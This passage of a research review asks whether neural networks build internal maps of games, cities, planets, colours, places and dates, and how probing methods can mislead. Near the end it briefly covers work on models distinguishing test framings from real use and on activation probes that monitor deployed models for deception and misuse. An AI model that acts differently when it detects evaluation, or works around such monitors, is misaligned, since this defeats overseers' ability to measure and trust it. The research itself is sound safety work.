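Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about move 30, the network sometimes identified all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where their probes first read the whole board correctly. This became more common as the game went on. When few squares are empty, a simpler rule may be enough to find the legal moves. Editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions in these positions, so it seems to use the board as well as some shortcuts.

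None of this rules out a map, since an accurate map can be built from local pieces. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats Othello-GPT as having an internal model of the game, and stresses that legality depends on discs across the whole board and not just on the previous move. However, the legality of any single move depends only on the lines running out from its square, and there are at most eight. A large enough collection of local rules could cover every square, though it might be less reliable in unusual positions.

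Two re-examinations broadly support the view that the network tracks the game. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and report that all of them learned the board layout, with very similar features. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that Othello-GPT gives little probability to illegal moves, although the total rises during the game and reaches 7.1 per cent by move 58. Li and colleagues reported a much lower error rate, but they counted only the most probable move, so the two results are compatible.

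Cao and colleagues also trained linear probes that distinguished legal moves from illegal ones, and moves onto occupied squares from moves that trapped nothing. They then tried to detect illegal moves without a trained probe, by measuring how much the activation vector changed from one move to the next. An illegal move scored higher than a legal one about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They left open whether the network uses any of these differences.

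### Why legal moves are not enough

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a network can make legal moves without tracking anything. In the paper's version of Connect-4, players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

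Vafa and colleagues took stricter tests from automata theory. A deterministic finite automaton has a finite number of states and a rule that gives the next state for each state and move. Othello is such a system, and so is a taxi ride if its state is the current intersection and the destination. According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, if two states are really different, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. That sequence may have to be long. For example, in a game where players drop discs into columns, a column might have room for three more discs on one board and five on another. Both boards allow the next three discs in that column, and only the fourth distinguishes them.

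This leads to two tests. The compression test gives the network two different histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test uses histories that lead to different states and looks at the continuations that distinguish them, meaning those that are valid after one history but not the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network also treats as distinguishing, and precision is the share of the continuations the network treats as distinguishing that actually are.

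Vafa and colleagues prove that a network that always identified the legal next moves correctly would have recovered the whole automaton. This makes these small worlds easier than the case of Poland's capital, where a model could predict text perfectly and still be wrong about the world. But a network that is nearly always right about the next move doesn't necessarily recover a nearly correct automaton.

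### Taxi rides in Manhattan

They applied the tests to networks trained on directions for taxi rides between real pick-up and drop-off points in Manhattan. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a series of turns such as "north" and "east". The networks never received the street map, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with street lengths altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks through the city.

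| Measure | Shortest routes | Routes with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid next turn | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probe finds current intersection | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Valid routes, 1% detours | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
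| Valid routes, 10% detours | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, 50% detours | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Valid routes, 75% detours | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |

The networks performed very well by ordinary standards. Almost every turn followed a real street, and on journeys absent from its training data, the first network found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time. A linear probe could also usually identify which intersection the taxi had reached. But all three networks did badly on compression. The random-walk network scored 1.00 when Vafa and colleagues checked only the next turn, but 0.50 when they checked longer continuations.

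The compression test is strict, so the score of 0.50 is hard to interpret by itself. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations for each pair of histories and failed the pair if the network rejected a single turn in any of them. If continuations averaged 40 turns and errors were independent, a network that rejected one turn in about 1,700 would fail half the pairs. A low score therefore shows that the network's implied map has faults, but not how many.

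Vafa and colleagues drew the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes. They kept all the real intersections in place and used real streets whenever a route allowed it. When the network gave an impossible direction, they added the false street that best fit the turns that followed. The resulting map of Manhattan contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. A second map, made from correct routes with random mistakes inserted at the same rate, looked much more like the real city. So the network's errors were not just random slips on top of a correct map. But the false streets come from this method of interpreting its routes, and nobody found them in its activations.

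### What detours reveal

In the detour test, Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with a random valid one that still left a valid route to the destination. A driver with a map could find a new route from there, but the two networks trained on shortest routes usually couldn't.

A single detour seems to have been enough to make the first network fail. Its training routes averaged just under 40 turns. If each turn has a 1 per cent chance of a detour, about 32 per cent of such routes will include at least one. The network failed on 31 per cent of routes, roughly what we would expect if it failed on nearly every route with a detour.

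The random-walk network coped much better, although the strange map of Manhattan came from its routes. It still completed 97 per cent of journeys when half its turns were replaced. This is probably because random walks include many roundabout ways of reaching a place, whereas shortest-route training never includes a route that has already gone wrong. The network trained on shortest routes matches the city on the journeys it learned from, but not on what a driver should do after leaving them.

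Othello shows the same pattern. When Vafa and colleagues tested the networks from Li and colleagues, the one trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on both measures of distinction. It also completed at least 96 per cent of games legally at every rate at which its moves were replaced with other legal ones. The one trained on tournament games scored 0.00 on compression, and replacing 10 per cent of its moves cut the share of games it completed legally from 100 to 5 per cent. A collection of local rules can therefore produce a coherent board, but training on expert games alone didn't produce one.

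Vafa and colleagues found similar problems in language models that could solve a task. GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle they set whose clues left one possible arrangement. But its compression score was only 0.21, because when two sets of clues left exactly the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the result concerns their answers to prompts, not their activations.

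### Planets without gravity

A coherent map should also help with new tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* with what they call an inductive-bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise in one way rather than another from a few examples. Unlike a linear probe, this one trains the network further.

For Othello, they assigned 0 or 1 at random to each possible board and trained the network further on a small sample of games labelled in this way. Then they recorded its predictions for other games and repeated the procedure with new random labels. If two games lead to the same board, a network that generalises from the board should give them the same prediction. If they lead to different boards, its predictions should often differ. The two basic measures are

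R = P(m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) = φ(x′))

D = P(m(x) ≠ m(x′) when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

where x and x′ are sequences of moves, φ gives the true board, and m gives the prediction after the extra training. Both are needed, because a network that always predicted 1 would do perfectly on R.

Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. They then used the probe to test whether the network generalised from the quantities that matter in Newton's theory, which are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

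Next they trained the network to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. Its predictions were poor, even for our own solar system. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions in five samples of solar systems, and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance altogether. The same method recovered the correct law from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

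The choice of target may partly explain this failure. Planets of different masses follow almost the same path around a much heavier sun, so a network given only positions has very little information about a planet's mass. But this doesn't explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance, which can be calculated from the positions.

The network may correspond to the shapes of orbits but not to the forces that produce them. Kepler's laws likewise described the planets' paths accurately before Newton explained them. The difference matters to Churchland, who admired Newton for applying what he knew about falling stones to the moon. A network that can predict only the next position has learned nothing comparable that could be applied elsewhere.

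The Othello results suggest that networks learn which moves a board allows rather than the full board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a network of Othello-GPT's general type scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different boards. The same design without training on moves scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not made it more likely to generalise from the board. When Vafa and colleagues trained another kind of network to reconstruct the board itself, its boards often contained mistakes but allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones. Their networks also tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. What the networks learn seems to be enough for the original task, but not for a new one such as counting discs.

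These results are consistent with the earlier editing experiments. A network can use its representation of the board to predict legal moves and still fail to use it when further trained on a different task. Poor transfer also doesn't show that the information is missing, since the network may have learned an easier way to fit a small sample during the extra training.

### Knowing the place without knowing the streets

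The Manhattan networks are similarly puzzling, because a probe could find the taxi's location even though the implied street map was wrong. In Churchland's car display, by contrast, the map was good but the position was wrong.

Suppose, for example, that a taxi can reach the same intersection by two routes, which produce the activation vectors (5, 0.2) and (5, 0.9). The first number identifies the intersection, and the second depends on the route. A probe that reads the first number will identify the intersection correctly both times. But if a later layer allows a left turn only when the second number is below 0.5, the network will allow the turn after the first route and reject it after the second. The same streets leave the intersection whichever way the taxi arrived, so one of these responses must be wrong.

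In this example, changing the 5 to a 6 might make the network give directions suited to another intersection. An intervention can therefore show that a network uses a location without showing that it uses *only* the facts that matter there. To test that, we have to vary the history while keeping the true state fixed, as the compression test does.

A probe's average score can also hide where a correspondence fails. The probe for the shortest-route network identified the right intersection 91 per cent of the time on ordinary routes, but the network failed mostly after detours, which created a kind of route history absent from its training data. Running the same probe after each detour would help to show whether the activations still encoded the taxi's correct location when the network produced wrong directions.

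## Do language models hold maps of places, times and colours?

The Othello and Manhattan networks learned from lists of moves in small worlds with exact rules, whereas most language models learn from ordinary writing. Such writing mentions Lisbon and Madrid, or red and orange, far more often than it gives their coordinates. Geographers and colour scientists have measured those coordinates, so researchers can check whether a model's activation vectors for the words are arranged like the places or colours they name.

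### Colour words

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three language models trained only on text. They used data from a study in which 51 speakers of American English named 330 colour samples. The researchers located each sample in CIELAB, a space with axes for lightness, red versus green, and blue versus yellow, in which distance corresponds to how different two colours look. They placed each of the 18 most common colour words at the average position of the samples that people gave that name. They also averaged the activation vectors that each model produced for each word in simple sentences like "the skirt is red".

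They then compared the similarities between words in the two spaces, much as Laakso and Cottrell had done with colour networks, but used a rank correlation called Kendall's τ. The spaces agree about two pairs of colours if the same pair is more similar in both, and τ is the share of comparisons on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. BERT's best layer scored 0.24, so it agreed with CIELAB on about 62 per cent of comparisons, against 50 per cent by chance. When the researchers shuffled the colours, they found no significant correlation.

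The two spaces do resemble each other, but only loosely. Violet was close to purple, lavender and pink in both, but the order within such groups did not match consistently. FastText, an older method that gives every word a single fixed vector, scored 0.23. Since BERT's score is the best of many layers and fastText has only one set of vectors to test, this comparison gives little reason to think that BERT's map of colours is better.

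A second test produced higher scores, but it is less informative than it looks. Abdou and colleagues represented each colour sample by the average of its names' vectors, weighted by how many people used each name, and trained a linear model to predict the sample's coordinates from that average. With BERT's best layer, the model explained 76 percentage points more of the variation than it did with shuffled coordinates. But a sample that half the speakers call blue and half call green gets a vector halfway between the two words. The averaging therefore puts the speakers' judgements into the vectors, and it would do so just as well with eighteen random vectors. This probably explains why simple counts of neighbouring words also scored between 70 and 72.

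### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract an actual map of the world from Llama-2 and Pythia, two families of language models. They trained only the probes used to extract it. Williams mistakenly says that they trained the models on descriptions of dates and locations, which would make the result much less surprising.

They put each name into a model, recorded the activation vector at the name's last word or word fragment, and trained a linear probe to predict the latitude and longitude or the date from that vector. The table gives the results for the largest Llama-2 model, with 70 billion weights.

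| Names | Number | R² | Error | Error, group left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.91 | 0.071 | 0.164 (country) |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.86 | 0.121 | 0.188 (state) |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.36 | 0.262 | 0.433 (borough) |
| Historical figures, year of death | 37,539 | 0.84 | 0.115 | 0.119 (century) |
| Songs, films and books, release date | 31,321 | 0.89 | 0.105 | 0.122 (decade) |
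| News headlines, publication date | 28,389 | 0.75 | 0.182 | 0.200 (year) |

R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the probe explains for names outside its training data. To calculate the error for Lisbon, Gurnee and Tegmark counted how many other places had predicted positions closer to the real Lisbon than Lisbon's own. They divided that count by the total number of places, then averaged the results over every name. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5. They preferred this measure to kilometres because a mistake of 500 kilometres matters more on the east coast of the United States than in Siberia.

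Probes with a hidden layer did little better than linear ones. Asking for a place's location before giving its name made almost no difference, but putting ten random words or word parts before the name made the probes less accurate. Larger models gave better results, and Llama-2 did much better than Pythia, which was trained on far less text. The poor result for New York is probably due to obscure schools, bridges and housing projects that few people write about.

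### Labels or coordinates?

A probe can predict places' coordinates with a high R² even if the model holds no map. Suppose the activation space has a separate direction for each country, all perpendicular. No country is then closer to Norway than any other. A probe can still multiply the Norway direction by 62 and the Spain direction by 40, their rough latitudes, and so put every town near the middle of its country. The geography would be in the probe, which learned it from the coordinates in its training data.

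Gurnee and Tegmark tested this possibility by leaving a whole country out of the probe's training data. If the model had only separate country labels, the probe would have no basis for placing the missing country. The error rose from 0.071 to 0.164, which is still much better than chance. The probe usually placed a missing country in the right general direction but in the wrong place. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this weak evidence for coordinates, because labels for larger regions could have the same effect. If Norway and Sweden share a label for northern Europe, a probe that has learned about Sweden can place Norway roughly. The results for dates are more impressive, since leaving out a century barely increased the error.

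They also found single units whose activity followed location or date, although training had never rewarded this directly. The activity of one unit in the smallest Llama-2 model had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. When they gave the model a title and creator followed by "was written in 19", holding this unit at different values changed the predicted decade. Switching off one "space" unit mainly made the model worse at predicting climate details, such as the code for a tropical savanna. That unit may track how hot a place is and follow latitude only because the two are related.

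### How word counts can make a map

A network can learn a layout without receiving any locations if things that are close together also tend to appear together in its training data. Ghiselli-Crippa and Munro demonstrated this in *Effects of Spatial and Temporal Contiguity on the Acquisition of Spatial Information* (1999), using a layout of 28 uniquely labelled points. An imaginary observer looked from each point to one of its neighbours, with probabilities that depended on distance, and a network with 20 hidden units learned to predict the next label. After training, distances between the network's hidden activation vectors correlated with distances in the layout.

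The network trained on labels alone learned mostly which points were neighbours. Only 66 of the 378 pairs were neighbours, and the rest were all roughly similar distances apart in the hidden layer. In networks that also had to predict each point's coordinates, the distances between non-neighbours matched the layout much more closely.

An invented example shows how the same thing can happen with text. Ashby, Burton, Colby and Denham lie at equal intervals along a road. A collection of texts mentions each town in 800 passages, and the number of passages that mention both towns in a pair halves with each extra interval between them.

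| | Ashby | Burton | Colby | Denham |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 800 | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| Burton | 400 | 800 | 400 | 200 |
| Colby | 200 | 400 | 800 | 400 |
| Denham | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |

Suppose a program gives each town a vector and adjusts the vectors until the dot product of any two equals their count in the table divided by 800. Call this number s. It is 1 for a town with itself and 0.5 for neighbours, and the distance between two towns is

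√(1 + 1 − 2s)

Neighbouring towns are therefore 1 apart, towns two steps apart are about 1.22 apart, and the end towns are about 1.32 apart. Along the direction of greatest spread, the four points lie at positions proportional to 2, 1, −1 and −2. The program has recovered the order of the towns without receiving any locations.

The real distances between the towns are in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3, but the larger ones are shrunk on the map, and the points lie along a curve. A linear probe can straighten it. The towns lie at 2, 1, −1 and −2 along one direction and at 1, −2, 2 and −1 along another. Adding 1.4 times the first set of numbers to 0.2 times the second gives 3, 1, −1 and −3, which are equally spaced.

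The layout also reflects how often the towns appear together in text when this doesn't match their positions along the road. If Ashby and Denham, the towns at either end, had a famous football rivalry and appeared together in 400 passages, the four points would form a ring with Ashby and Denham next to each other.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out the general theory. They assume that how often two words occur together depends only on the distance between the things they stand for:

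p(a, b) = p(a) p(b) C(D(a, b))

Here D is the distance in space or time, and C is a function that typically falls as distance grows. Dividing both sides by p(a) p(b) and taking the logarithm gives the pointwise mutual information from the argument for the Platonic representation hypothesis. It equals log C(D), so it depends only on distance. A program that fits its word vectors to this quantity will arrange them according to distances in the world. The theory predicts a circle for the months, an open curve for historical years and a curved sheet for places. It also predicts that a linear probe can read the coordinates from a few of the main directions.

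Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in simple word vectors trained on Wikipedia, in text-embedding models and in language models. The match was only approximate for the 48 contiguous US states, which are irregularly spaced. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) applies the *Manifold Probe*, a newer method for detecting curved layouts directly, to Gurnee and Tegmark's data. The probe fits several smooth functions of a date or location to Llama-2's activations, instead of the date or location alone.

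A map can form even when neighbouring items never occur together in the data. Karkada and colleagues deleted every count of two months occurring together from their Wikipedia data, and the word vectors for the months still formed a circle in the right order. The order could be recovered from other words, because months at similar times of year occur with similar words. "Ski", for example, occurs more with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite.

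### How much do word associations explain?

Word associations can produce a map, but this doesn't show that they produced all of Llama-2's map. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's tests on world places and historical figures, using fixed word vectors instead of a language model's activations. He represented each name by the average of its words' vectors, which ignores word order and context.

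He also used "entity vectors", which represent Wikipedia articles instead of words. Paris, Texas, and Paris, France, can therefore have completely different vectors, whereas a language model has to infer from the name which place is meant. The table compares four kinds of vector on the names that have an entity vector.

| Vectors | R² for latitude | Typical error for places | Correlation within countries (latitude) | R² for year of death |
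|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | 0.48 | 3,480 km | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia entity vectors | 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 0.77 | 1,192 km | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 0.89 | 758 km | 0.36 | 0.82 |

Barenholtz looked for words that could supply information about a place's location. The further east a place was, the more its name's vector resembled those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising". The vectors for western places were closer to those for "purdue" and "ucla", both American universities. "Dengue" was among the words most associated with the south. Together, these words provide a lot of information about where a place is, though none of them gives a coordinate.

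He concludes that most of the language models' advantage comes from sorting places into the right country and people into the right century. If we replace each of the Llama-2 probe's predictions with the average for the place's true country, R² for latitude rises from 0.88 to 0.93, so the probe's finer distinctions made its predictions less accurate overall.

This is a serious objection to using R² as evidence of a detailed map. But R² also obscures important differences. Pythia and the entity vectors have almost the same R² for latitude, yet Pythia's typical error is less than half as large. Barenholtz's point about centuries is weaker. Anyone who knows the right century is less than 100 years out on a timeline of nearly 3,000 years, so that knowledge is bound to account for almost all the variation. Placing people in the right one of about thirty centuries is a good part of what a timeline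 does, provided the activations encode the order of the centuries and don't just distinguish them.

Llama-2's activations also seem to hold more local detail than the world probe uses. When Barenholtz removed everything in them that country labels could predict, a new probe still ordered places within their countries, with a correlation of 0.55 for latitude. Also removing whatever the static vectors could predict lowered the correlation to 0.46. Gurnee and Tegmark's probe for US places, which Barenholtz did not re-examine, explained 80 per cent of the variation inside a single country even in the smallest Llama-2 model. States might play the role there that countries play on the world map, but they are much smaller.

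Probes were less accurate when larger groups were left out of their training data. When a continent was missing, probes on every kind of vector did worse than guessing the average position of the missing places. This suggests that Gurnee and Tegmark's better results for missing countries depended on having neighbouring countries in the training data. It doesn't rule out a map, because a linear probe fitted to one part of a curved map may fail badly on another. When a fifth of the historical figures were left out at a time, in blocks by year of death, Llama-2 reached an R² of only 0.19, but the fixed vectors all scored below zero. Llama-2's ordering of dates therefore extends slightly beyond the periods the probe was trained on.

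Both studies used models from 2023 or earlier, and the larger models in Gurnee and Tegmark's study did better. Newer models might outperform the fixed vectors by a wider margin.

### Relations stated in the prompt

Fixed associations don't determine whether a particular cup is on a particular table, so arrangements that appear only in the prompt offer a different test. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama 3.2 model short descriptions such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six spatial relations. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly, but the descriptions already contained the word for it.

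If the six relations fit together like directions in ordinary space, "behind" should be the exact reverse of "in front". At layer 24, "in front" was 84 degrees away from the reverse of "behind", so the two were almost perpendicular. The corresponding angles were 63 degrees for "above" and "below" and 15 degrees for "left" and "right". When Tehenan and colleagues kept only three dimensions that captured much of the variation, the angles fell to between 5 and 12 degrees.

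Tehenan and colleagues' reduced space looks like a map of ordinary space, but they obtained it by discarding most of the activation space, and some of the improvement may come from this method. If we place the centre midway between any two points and keep only the line that joins them, the points become exact opposites, whatever they stand for. The evidence from combined directions has a similar weakness. In the reduced space, the vector for "above and left" was within 1 degree of the sum of the vectors for "above" and "left", compared with 66 degrees in the full space. But the phrase contains both words, so averaging fixed word vectors would give roughly the same result. Tehenan and colleagues also report that adding these directions to the activations can steer the model's output, which is better evidence that the model uses them.

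In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) tested whether models build a layout from facts they have just read. They used 11 models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-3 families and 14 kinds of problem, including family trees and comparisons of age. In a typical problem, Alice has a daughter Beth, Beth has a daughter Carol, and the model has to work out how Alice and Carol are related. Models with more than about ten billion weights usually succeeded, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names and remembering which names people mention together could not have helped.

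Qin and colleagues then asked how the model represents the family in its activations. It might give each person a position, as on a map, so that Carol's activations already encode that she is two generations below Alice. Or it might store only the two links and combine them when asked how Carol and Alice are related.

To find out, they used a second text in which Alice has a *mother* Beth, and Beth has a daughter Carol, so Carol is Alice's sister. They copied the activations for the second relationship and for Carol from this text into the first. The model should then treat Carol as Alice's sister if those activations encoded her position in the whole family, but still as Alice's granddaughter if they encoded only her link to Beth. The models mostly answered as if the activations encoded only the direct link, though in some cases, particularly with family trees, their answers shifted towards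 the other prediction.

In another experiment, Qin and colleagues changed a small part of what the model had stored about Alice. The model still identified Beth as Alice's daughter but named Daisy, a woman from a different text, as Beth's mother. Both answers can't fit in one family tree. Positions on a map couldn't produce this combination either, because if one place is next to another, the second is also next to the first.

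So the models can handle new relations flexibly, but they seem to do it mainly with a list of links rather than a map. This is a problem for Churchland's claim that reasoning depends on a map of the subject. He could reply that two links are too few to be worth mapping, and that a model may build a map only for subjects that appear thousands of times in its training text.

### A map of the world or a map of talk?

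A model can acquire a map of the world from word statistics because writing partly mirrors the world, as the islanders' messages did in the octopus example. Llama-2 may therefore have learned where places are by learning which words go together, although these are often presented as rival explanations of its map.

People learn in this way too. Abdou and colleagues cite studies in which people blind from birth had a striking grasp of which colours are similar and what colours things are. They must have learned much of this from what others say, and we don't usually conclude that their beliefs are only about words. But blind people have also handled lemons and felt the heat of the sun, so their colour words connect with things in ways that a text-only model's do not.

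The explanations make different predictions where the way people talk about the world differs from the way it is. In Abdou and colleagues' study, colour words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched CIELAB less well, as we would expect if the models were mapping how people talk. Words that described a wider range of things matched better.

A similar test for places would use pairs that people mention together far more or less often than their distance suggests, such as Ashby and Denham, which have a football rivalry. Ghiselli-Crippa and Munro ran a small version of this test by keeping the sequence of labels but scrambling the coordinates that the network also had to predict. Points next to each other in the sequence could then be far apart in space. Partway through training, they fitted an equation that predicted the distance between two hidden vectors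 from both kinds of distance. The main coefficient was 3.4 for distance in the sequence and 0.3 for distance in space.

If researchers did the same with a language model, a large coefficient for kilometres would be evidence that its layout reflects more than how often places occur together. Counting shared mentions would be too crude a comparison, since the months still formed a circle without any. A fairer test would predict the distance between two places' activation vectors from both the kilometres between them and the distance between their Wikipedia entity vectors. Even if kilometres were the better predictor, the layout could still come from subtler patterns in writing. Whether it is *about* places would then depend partly on the model's task and how the layout helps with it.

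The two kinds of map can also coexist in one model. A writer completing "London and" has reason to think of Paris or New York before Luton, while someone looking for the nearest airport needs the real distances. A model that can handle both tasks needs both kinds of information, and it could store them along different directions. The overall distance between its vectors for London and Luton would then combine the two, and researchers would have to find out which kind of information each answer depends on.

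## If a concept can be decoded from activations, does the network use it?

Researchers extracted Llama-2's map of places with probes, but a probe can also find information that a network never uses. In the toy network, for example, a line sorted four objects by the length of their names but had no effect on the output. This problem matters in practice because many people now use the state-space picture as a method for finding concepts. They collect examples of a concept, find where the activation vectors lie, fit a probe or a direction to them, and name the result.

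### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, turned this method into a test for image classifiers. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether stripes affect how a network recognises zebras. She collects photographs of striped things and random photographs, and records the activation vectors both sets produce in one layer. She then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of vectors. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector for stripes.

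Next she takes photographs of zebras and calculates how the network's zebra score would respond to a tiny step in that direction:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the activation vector for photograph x, h is the zebra score that later layers compute from it, ∇h lists how fast the score rises with each unit's activation, and v is the concept activation vector, scaled to length 1. The result of the test is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive.

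This share can mislead because it doesn't reflect the size of S. The toy network's output adds units 1 and 2 and subtracts unit 3, so ∇h is (1, 1, −1) for every picture. The name-length direction, (1, 0, 1), gives S = 0. If the classifier's fit tilted that direction slightly, to (1, 0.01, 1), every picture would have a tiny positive S, and name length would get a perfect score. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues repeat the fit, typically 500 times, with new random photographs, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. This check would reject a concept whose score came from a tilt that varied at random, but not if the tilt always went the same way.

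In two widely used classifiers, the test showed that stripes mattered for zebras, red for fire engines and the concept *female* for aprons. To check the test against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written across them, and varied how often the captions were wrong. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much it relied on the image, and the concept scores for cabs and cucumbers closely matched that accuracy. They also showed 50 people maps of the pixels that most affected the networks' answers. These people were right only 52 per cent of the time about whether the image or the caption mattered more, which is about as often as by guessing.

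The name of a concept vector comes from whoever chose the examples. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their closeness to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes ranked highest, so the vector may have had more to do with suits than with running a company.

Researchers who study language models often use a simpler method, which *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) illustrates. It takes 16 pairs of prompts that set the same task, one framed as real use (x⁺) and the other as a test (x⁻), and averages the differences between their activation vectors a:

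v = (1/16) Σ [a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻)]

The direction used to detect how the model's activations respond to the framing also steers the model's behaviour when added to those activations. In five of the six models, the direction separated the two framings best in the middle or later layers. In the sixth, it worked only in the first few layers.

Developers also run probes on models in public use. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) lists probes that monitor for misuse, deception and high-stakes conversations, and attributes their appeal to how little computation they add, since they reuse activations that the model computes anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes designs more complex than a single weighted sum. Such a monitor can be useful even if the model doesn't use the direction it reads, as long as that direction keeps distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless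 ones. Explaining the model's behaviour also requires knowing whether the model uses the direction.

### When the probe does the work

A probe trained on thousands of labelled examples may learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a "control task", which assigns each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stays the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be an adverb. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

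| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe did almost as well on nonsense as on grammar, so its score of 97.3 per cent on grammar is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe scored only 0.1 points lower on grammar and was much worse at memorising.

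An untrained network provides a second baseline. Hewitt and Liang replaced the layers that relate each word to its context with layers of random weights. A linear probe on this network still identified parts of speech with 96.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 97.2 and 96.6 for the first and second trained layers. Most words have one usual part of speech, so a probe that can recognise a word can often label it correctly. On the control task's random labels, the probe scored about 76 per cent with the untrained network but only 65 per cent with the second trained layer. That layer makes words harder to recognise, yet the probe identifies parts of speech just as well from it, so training probably added some information about grammar.

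Control tasks have their own weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task always gives "love" the same label, although the word can be a noun or a verb, so the ideal probe for the control task only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method scored 74 per cent on random labels, which would make it the least selective of the methods it compared, although its other tests suggested the opposite. It questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe. Activations that clearly encode which word is present will make any such labels easier to learn.

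The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still recommends selectivity, but researchers now also adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activation vectors from a model's written-out reasoning will rescue an answer when copied into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning do so more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a vector's position. To test for this, the paper shuffles the labels among vectors from the same position. All 50 probes in its main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so they were not relying on position alone.

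### One direction, several readings

Researchers also commonly interpret a unit or a direction by looking at the inputs that score highest on it. In the toy network, the apple scores higher than the plum on unit 1, and the saw scores higher than the hammer. Someone who tested only fruits might call it an apple unit, and someone who tested only tools might call it a saw unit. Testing all four pictures shows that the unit mainly separates fruits from tools.

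Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found the same thing in a real language model. They looked at the sentences that most activated one unit in BERT's last layer. In a collection of questions from the website Quora, these sentences asked about the meanings of songs. In text from Wikipedia, they described events and began with a date, and in novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Across four collections of text, the units the researchers examined had an average of 2.5 different readings each.

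Random directions looked as meaningful as units. Two annotators read lists of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-scoring or random. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the lists for units, 82 per cent of those for random directions and 14 per cent of those made up of random sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to the layout of BERT's activation space. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ten furthest points in almost any direction are likely to be neighbours and to have something in common. The four collections also occupy different regions, so each has its own outermost cluster.

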